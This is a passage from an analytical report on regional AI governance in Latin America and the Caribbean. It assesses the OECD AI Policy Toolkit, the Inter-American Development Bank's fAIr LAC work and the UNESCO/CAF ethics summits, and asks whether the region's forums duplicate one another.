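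The second part searches for examples of how other countries have addressed those gaps. It draws on OECD reports and the OECD.AI policy database, which held 2,297 initiatives at release. Three language models assess whether each candidate document is relevant, and OECD analysts review the unclear cases. For each priority, users see up to three examples from their region or up to ten from the whole world. They can then ask questions about a single document and see the relevant page beside the answer. This is slower than getting one summary of everything, but it makes errors easier to catch.

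A well-matched policy may not be a good policy, because governments submit the database entries themselves and the OECD does not check whether the measures worked. An official in Paraguay could learn that Chile has a training scheme for civil servants, but not whether anyone benefited from it. The OECD also has not yet tested the three models' judgements against a fixed set of human judgements. A third part, with factsheets on good practice, is still to come.

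The questionnaire offers "no" and "don't know" as a single answer, so a ministry that lacks a policy looks the same as one whose official hasn't heard of it. The OECD also left out policy priorities for which it had no relevant examples, so a government can't use the questionnaire to discover that it lacks a measure nobody has documented. This omission matters most for poorer countries outside the OECD, where the organisation wants to collect more examples.

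### The December 2025 workshop and the bank's share

The OECD held four workshops while designing the toolkit: two in Southeast Asia, one in Africa and one for Latin America and the Caribbean. It also interviewed 14 officials and development agency staff, five of them from the IDB's region. Costa Rica, the OECD and the IDB hosted the Latin American workshop in December 2025, alongside a wider regional dialogue on AI policy in San José.

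According to the agenda in the IDB's *Regional Dialogue on AI Policies in Latin America and the Caribbean*, the day began with presentations of the OECD AI Principles and the IDB Group's AI framework. Participants then discussed the region's difficulties with trustworthy AI, shared experiences and commented on the planned website. Three countries, one each from Central America, the Caribbean and South America, presented their priority sectors.

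Participants asked for a tool that would guide governments rather than evaluate them, and they did not want a blank answer to imply failure. They also liked the idea of filling in the questionnaire together and in stages. The released version largely follows these wishes, but the region was not the only influence, because the OECD heard similar requests in other workshops and interviews. The OECD withheld the names of individual countries, so readers can't tell which governments in the region made these requests.

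The request was reasonable, because a ministry with three people working on AI has little to gain from a low score and may answer more honestly if no one is going to rank it. The drawback is that citizens and journalists can't use the results to hold a government to the Principles it signed.

The OECD led the project, and the IDB is one of nine supporters it names, along with Costa Rica, Japan, the United Kingdom, the European Union, France, Italy, South Korea and the French development agency. The public documents credit the bank with general support, co-hosting one workshop and presenting its framework there. They don't give a sum of money or identify any part of the website that IDB staff designed. Costa Rica, Japan and the United Kingdom helped organise the release event, and the draft agenda in the OECD's *Advancing International Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists no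 IDB speaker. The OECD thanks the bank as a whole, so these documents are weak evidence of a partnership with fAIr LAC in particular.

Users should also treat the first release as a trial. The original plan included pilot tests with selected countries in early 2026. The OECD gathered reactions to prototypes in March, but it did not formally test the whole product from start to finish before releasing it. Ministers at the OECD's June meeting took note of a "Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit" (OECD, 2026). In a post on the release, Costa Rica's minister expected to be able to point to countries the toolkit had helped within a year, by June 2027 (OECD, 2026).

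Officials will find little about the IDB's experience on OECD.AI. The OECD's *AI initiatives from Inter-American Development Bank* lists two entries, one for fAIr LAC and one for DeclaraBID, a platform for checking public officials' asset declarations. The fAIr LAC entry dates only from July 2025 and describes the initiative in two sentences. It gives 2020 as the starting year, a year later than the bank does, and reports no results from the hubs or pilots.

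## Where does the IDB stand among UNESCO, CAF and the region's governments?

fAIr LAC's list of allies includes UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, and CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. Those two have their own programme on AI ethics, built around summits of the region's ministers, and the IDB has no visible part in running it. The documented work that the IDB and UNESCO share comes down to one study and one website, and the OECD took part in both.

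*The Effects of AI on the Working Lives of Women* (Collett, Neff and Gouvea Gomes, 2022), published in March 2022, reviews existing research and adds case studies, including one on women's digital skills in Latin America. Clementine Collett worked at Oxford, Gina Neff at Cambridge and Livia Gouvea Gomes at the IDB, which catalogues the study under fAIr LAC. The three thank fAIr LAC's coordinator and the same two OECD.AI staff who helped with the data science toolkit, so a small group seems to have been behind both publications.

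The study covers working life from the skills employers ask for, through job adverts and hiring, to monitoring at work. Five of its six findings are recommendations: retrain women workers, bring more women into science and AI design, allow for differences between countries, share responsibility among governments, companies and universities, and do more research. The other finding concerns stereotypes, such as the idea that caring and helping are women's work, which virtual assistants may reinforce.

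Collett and colleagues found no definite answer on how automation will change women's jobs, and little research on whether software that monitors staff affects women's chances of promotion. Most of the research they reviewed came from rich countries, which limits its use to a bank that lends in Latin America. The study came out eight months before ChatGPT. Although the organisations published it jointly, its opinions are those of its three authors, and it is not a shared policy.

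The website, globalpolicy.ai, is a portal to data, research and good practice in AI policy. According to the IDB, eight organisations launched it: the bank, UNESCO, the OECD, the UN, the World Bank Group, the Council of Europe, the European Commission and the EU's agency for fundamental rights. They wanted to help policymakers and the public find their way around international work on AI. The bank's announcement is undated and doesn't name anyone responsible for keeping the portal current, a serious omission for a guide to a field that changes every few months. Joining a portal also takes much less work than writing a study.

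### The ethics summits and their partner bank

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It is voluntary, like the OECD AI Principles, but nearly every country in the region formally backed it from the start. UNESCO offers governments two tools for applying it. They can use the Readiness Assessment Methodology to assess how prepared their country is for AI, and the Ethical Impact Assessment to assess the likely effects of a particular system.

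CAF became UNESCO's partner in this work in May 2022, when the two signed a letter of intent to put the Recommendation into practice in the region. They also promised a Regional AI Ethics Council of national and local governments, which would help develop methods, guidelines and training (CAF, 2022). Governments set up a working group at a first ministerial summit in Santiago, Chile, in October 2023, and it seems to have taken the council's place.

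The second summit, in Montevideo in October 2024, produced the *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024). It lists 11 products in five areas, most of them due within 12 months. They include a method for drafting AI regulation, a framework for AI literacy, a study of racism and discrimination in AI for public security, and a study of the region's demand for computing power. Governments and the working group lead the work, while UNESCO and CAF provide technical and financial support.

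The roadmap doesn't mention the IDB. The omission isn't necessarily a snub, because one of the roadmap's stated purposes is to set priorities for UNESCO's and CAF's own support.

The bank does appear in a declaration from two months earlier. Ministers and senior officials from 17 countries adopted it in August 2024 and named it after the Colombian city of Cartagena. It followed on from Santiago but was not a formal UNESCO summit declaration. According to the OECD's *Cartagena de Indias Declaration for Governance* (2026), they acknowledged the support of UNESCO in particular, as well as that of CAF, the European Union, the IDB, the Organization of American States (OAS) and ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for the region. This is evidence that governments regarded the bank as active in the field, but it doesn't show what the bank contributed.

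The third summit took place in Santo Domingo on 25 and 26 June 2026. Delegations approved a roadmap for 2026–2027 that again has five areas and covers 12 months. The OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026) lists its planned outputs, including a regional group of specialists in disinformation and AI, a playbook for responding quickly to incidents, an open online course on gender and AI, and a regional standard for data infrastructure. Governments also made the working group permanent and committed to a summit every year. The 2024 roadmap had already assumed annual summits, but 20 months passed between the second and the third. The OECD's summary of the declaration credits UNESCO and CAF with backing the summit and does not mention the IDB.

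In SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026), Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's AI ethics work in Latin America, sensibly suggests judging the process mainly by how many countries turn the commitments into policy, not by how many documents it produces. The ministers in Santo Domingo credited the first roadmap with progress on regional instruments for governing AI, but these are outputs, and most of what they planned next also consists of guides, courses, studies and meetings. Federico Lecumberry, a machine learning professor in Uruguay who did not attend, welcomed the work on disinformation but told SciDev.Net that the word "sovereignty" was missing from the agreement.

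CAF's role extends beyond the summits. *The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*, a 2022 OECD report on the region by Berryhill and Zapata, states that the project would not have been possible without CAF's contributions. The OECD and CAF interviewed officials and held in-depth missions with Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Paraguay and Uruguay, two of which also had fAIr LAC hubs. CAF, rather than the IDB, was therefore the OECD's development bank partner for its main study of AI in the region's governments.

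CAF lends in this field as well as hosting summits. It plans to put more than $12 billion over five years into projects with a significant digital component, according to News Millenium's *CAF convoca a América Latina y el Caribe a definir su papel* (2026). The sum for technology itself is probably smaller, since a road or hospital project with a large digital part could count in full.

### The e-government network

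The IDB's contacts are strongest among officials who run government technology. Many of them meet in Red GEALC, which Gob.pe's *Inter-American Network of Digital Government (Red Gealc)* describes as a network of the digital government agencies of OAS member countries. The bank presented fAIr LAC+ at the network's 2023 annual meeting.

At the October 2025 meeting in Guatemala, the network presented a cross-border digital identity scheme from the OAS, the IDB and others, according to vLex (2025). The scheme would let people use their national digital identity to access another country's online services. This work is much more practical than a declaration on ethics, and it needs the cooperation of the agencies that run the identity systems.

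The two circles overlapped in 2026 in at least one government, the Dominican Republic's. The country took over the network's presidency for that year and was chosen to host its ministerial meeting, according to Zol FM's *República Dominicana asumirá liderazgo regional en gobierno digital en 2026*, which quotes the head of OGTIC, the government's digital agency. OGTIC also convened the June ethics summit with UNESCO and CAF, according to Globethics' *Bringing Latin America's Voice to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

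### The San José dialogue

The IDB started its own forum on 4 and 5 December 2025, when it and the Costa Rican government held the first Regional Policy Dialogue on AI in San José, alongside the workshop for the OECD AI Policy Toolkit. According to the IDB, authorities from more than 20 countries attended and worked in groups by subregion. They discussed uses of AI in health, justice, public safety and administration. The programme includes speakers from the OECD, the UN's technology office, universities and ALETI, a federation of IT industry associations. It lists nobody from UNESCO or CAF, although one of the OECD's speakers, Carlos Santiso, had guided the 2022 report on the public sector when he worked for CAF.

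The bank's stated goal was to advance a regional roadmap for responsible AI in the public sector. The IDB page about the event has slides, interviews and photographs, but no roadmap or government commitments. The delegations' working groups met behind closed doors, so they may have agreed on more than the page shows. The bank also promised a second dialogue in 2026, but by early December there was no public sign that it had taken place.

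Emilio Pineda, the IDB manager responsible for work on public institutions, claimed that the more than 100 AI projects the IDB Group supports show that AI makes officials more productive and improves services. The number of projects isn't evidence of either effect, and even the bank's best-documented pilot, in Jalisco, could not isolate the software's effect.

The dialogue shares its name with a programme that the IDB has run since 2000 to bring senior officials together by subject. *Promoting Knowledge and Capacity Building Through the Regional Policy Dialogue*, by Bosch Mossi, Casas Rojas and colleagues, sets out the programme's funding for 2026 and 2027, which is $2 million for 20 networks on subjects from energy to migration. None of the networks is dedicated to AI, although those on open government and innovation could take it up.

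Their plan is most useful for explaining what the bank gains from such meetings. Officials tell the IDB what they need, and the bank turns some of those conversations into grants, loans and studies. After a 2025 meeting on open government, for example, it decided to fund work on public auditing and oversight in Peru, Colombia and Chile. In surveys after 28 events that year, 67% of government participants said they were interested in asking the bank for technical help, and 93% said they could apply what they had learned. These are participants' own assessments of events they had just attended. The bank's 2024 evaluation recommended clearer ways to turn dialogue into policy, and Bosch Mossi and colleagues plan new templates, surveys and staff exchanges in response.

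On September 21, 2026, IDB president Ilan Goldfajn led a high-level dialogue on AI, the same day as the bank's event with AS/COA for heads of state. After the dialogue, President Luis Abinader of the Dominican Republic called for an AI strategy for all of Latin America and argued that countries could develop and regulate AI at the same time, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Abinader participa en diálogo sobre IA del BID; destaca necesidad de estrategia* (2026). Less than three months earlier, his government had hosted the summit that approved a regional roadmap.

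### How the bank's regulation paper sees its role

*An Enabling Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Latin America* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) gives the fullest account of what the IDB could do alongside these bodies. The bank published the technical note in November and shared it in San José, but it isn't official policy because Eduardo Levy Yeyati, an Argentine economist, wrote it in his own name. He sees the bank as a "neutral broker, capacity builder, and enabler" that should help countries choose their own rules rather than prescribe a single model.

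He gives it three kinds of work. It would bring together governments, companies, researchers and civil society, and help countries recognise each other's evaluations of AI systems. It would train regulators and judges and draft practical tools, such as templates for public registers of AI systems and clauses for government contracts. It would also find money for institutions and data systems.

His strongest argument is about data and supports the less glamorous parts of that list. Drawing on an index by the OECD and the IDB, he reports that 70% of the region's countries have no public body responsible for data and 83% have no inventory of the data they hold. Without these, a government can't check whether an agency's AI system meets even a simple transparency rule. Europe's approach, which sets stricter duties for riskier systems, would be even harder to enforce. On this view, ministries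 need to list their databases before they adopt more principles.

To prevent fragmentation, Levy Yeyati recommends working through ECLAC's digital agenda, the region's AI index and what he calls the bank's own platforms, among them fAIr LAC and the e-government network. He mentions UNESCO for its Recommendation but omits CAF and the ministerial summits, although the second summit had taken place a year earlier. He should have considered both, given the plan's aim. He also overstates the bank's role by calling the e-government network its own, since the network's members are the agencies of OAS countries.

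The claim to neutrality also needs qualifying, because the IDB finances projects and gains business when meetings lead to requests for help. It doesn't sell AI systems, though, and it can talk to governments that distrust one another. Levy Yeyati also proposes an AI task force within the Americas Business Dialogue to connect companies with policymakers. He wants civil society in the wider discussions but proposes no similar body for it.

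### Duplication or a division of labour?

By the end of 2026 governments had at least five regional processes on AI or digital policy to follow.

| Process | Organisers | Latest known result | IDB's part in public accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics summits | Host governments, UNESCO, CAF | Roadmap for 2026–2027 | None named |
| eLAC, the region's digital agenda | ECLAC | Agenda to 2028 | None named |
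| Ibero-American AI alliance | Ministers from Latin America, Spain, Portugal and Andorra | Madrid Declaration | None named |
| Red GEALC | Digital agencies of OAS countries | Cross-border identity scheme | Partner in the scheme |
| Policy dialogue in San José | IDB, Costa Rica | Exchange of experience | Organiser |

The two newest agreements are an Ibero-American alliance and an ECLAC agenda. Ministers meeting in Madrid launched the alliance in early November, subject to ratification by the summit that followed. Its members would share data, computing power and work on language models in Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages, according to La Prensa's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026). On 2 December, governments meeting in São Paulo adopted the ECLAC agenda, which has 36 objectives, according to 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar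 colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026). The Madrid Declaration gives sovereignty the prominence that Lecumberry found lacking in Santo Domingo, and Marco Llinás, an ECLAC director, argued for sovereignty in comments on the new agenda.

The documents make it easy to argue that these efforts duplicate one another. The 2024 ethics roadmap, the Madrid alliance and ECLAC's agenda all deal with computing infrastructure. UNESCO's readiness assessment, the OECD's new policy questionnaire and the region's AI index all examine how well a country governs AI. A large ministry can assign each of these to a different team, but in a small Caribbean state the same two or three people may have to answer every questionnaire and attend every summit.

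Ministers in Cartagena wanted to work with existing processes, including eLAC, rather than duplicate them. The 2024 roadmap likewise called for coordination with eLAC and Red GEALC. It sets out what governments, the working group, UNESCO and CAF should do, but not how to divide the work with eLAC or Red GEALC, so each organisation can endorse coordination without changing what it does.

The other reading is that the forums do different jobs. UNESCO and CAF bring ministers together to agree on ethical aims, and the IDB helps administrations build and run things. Their starting points differ, but a government drafting a law could use both. The ethics roadmap requires regulation to be fully compatible with human rights law, while Levy Yeyati begins with adoption and investment. He also wants strict, binding rules for dangerous uses such as biometric surveillance.

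Education is a fair basis for comparison because almost all of these institutions work on it. The plans from the ethics process included a framework for AI literacy, and ECLAC has published a guide to using a regional framework of digital skills. In San José the IDB shared a paper on AI in schools. Its conclusion is that technology helps only when it comes with a clear teaching purpose, adequate infrastructure and trained teachers. The paper's advice to governments on running a school system can fit with the two frameworks, which cover what people should know.

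In 2021, fAIr LAC was starting a content assistant for Ceibal, the Uruguayan agency that is also involved in UNESCO's 2026 education observatory. Sharing a partner doesn't make the bank part of the observatory or prove that effort is being wasted. The IDB and UNESCO would duplicate work if Ceibal had to report the same information twice or test two versions of the same tool.

There is a division of labour, but nobody has agreed to it, and each bank does some of the other's work. CAF lends for digital projects as well as supporting summits, and the IDB has started to convene ministers and presidents around its own regional roadmap and strategy. The IDB adds least by convening, because governments already had a regional roadmap when it started. It adds more when it pays for a data inventory, trains the people who write government contracts or supports a pilot until a ministry can run it, because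 declarations don't provide that help.

Having more than one forum still has some value. No ethics summit was held in 2025, and the bank's second dialogue may have been delayed as well. Political agreement can also lapse quickly. Argentina and Paraguay signed the Cartagena declaration in 2024 but dissociated themselves from the Madrid agreements two years later. Officials from those countries could still work with the others through the e-government network or an IDB project, neither of which requires them to sign a statement of common values first.
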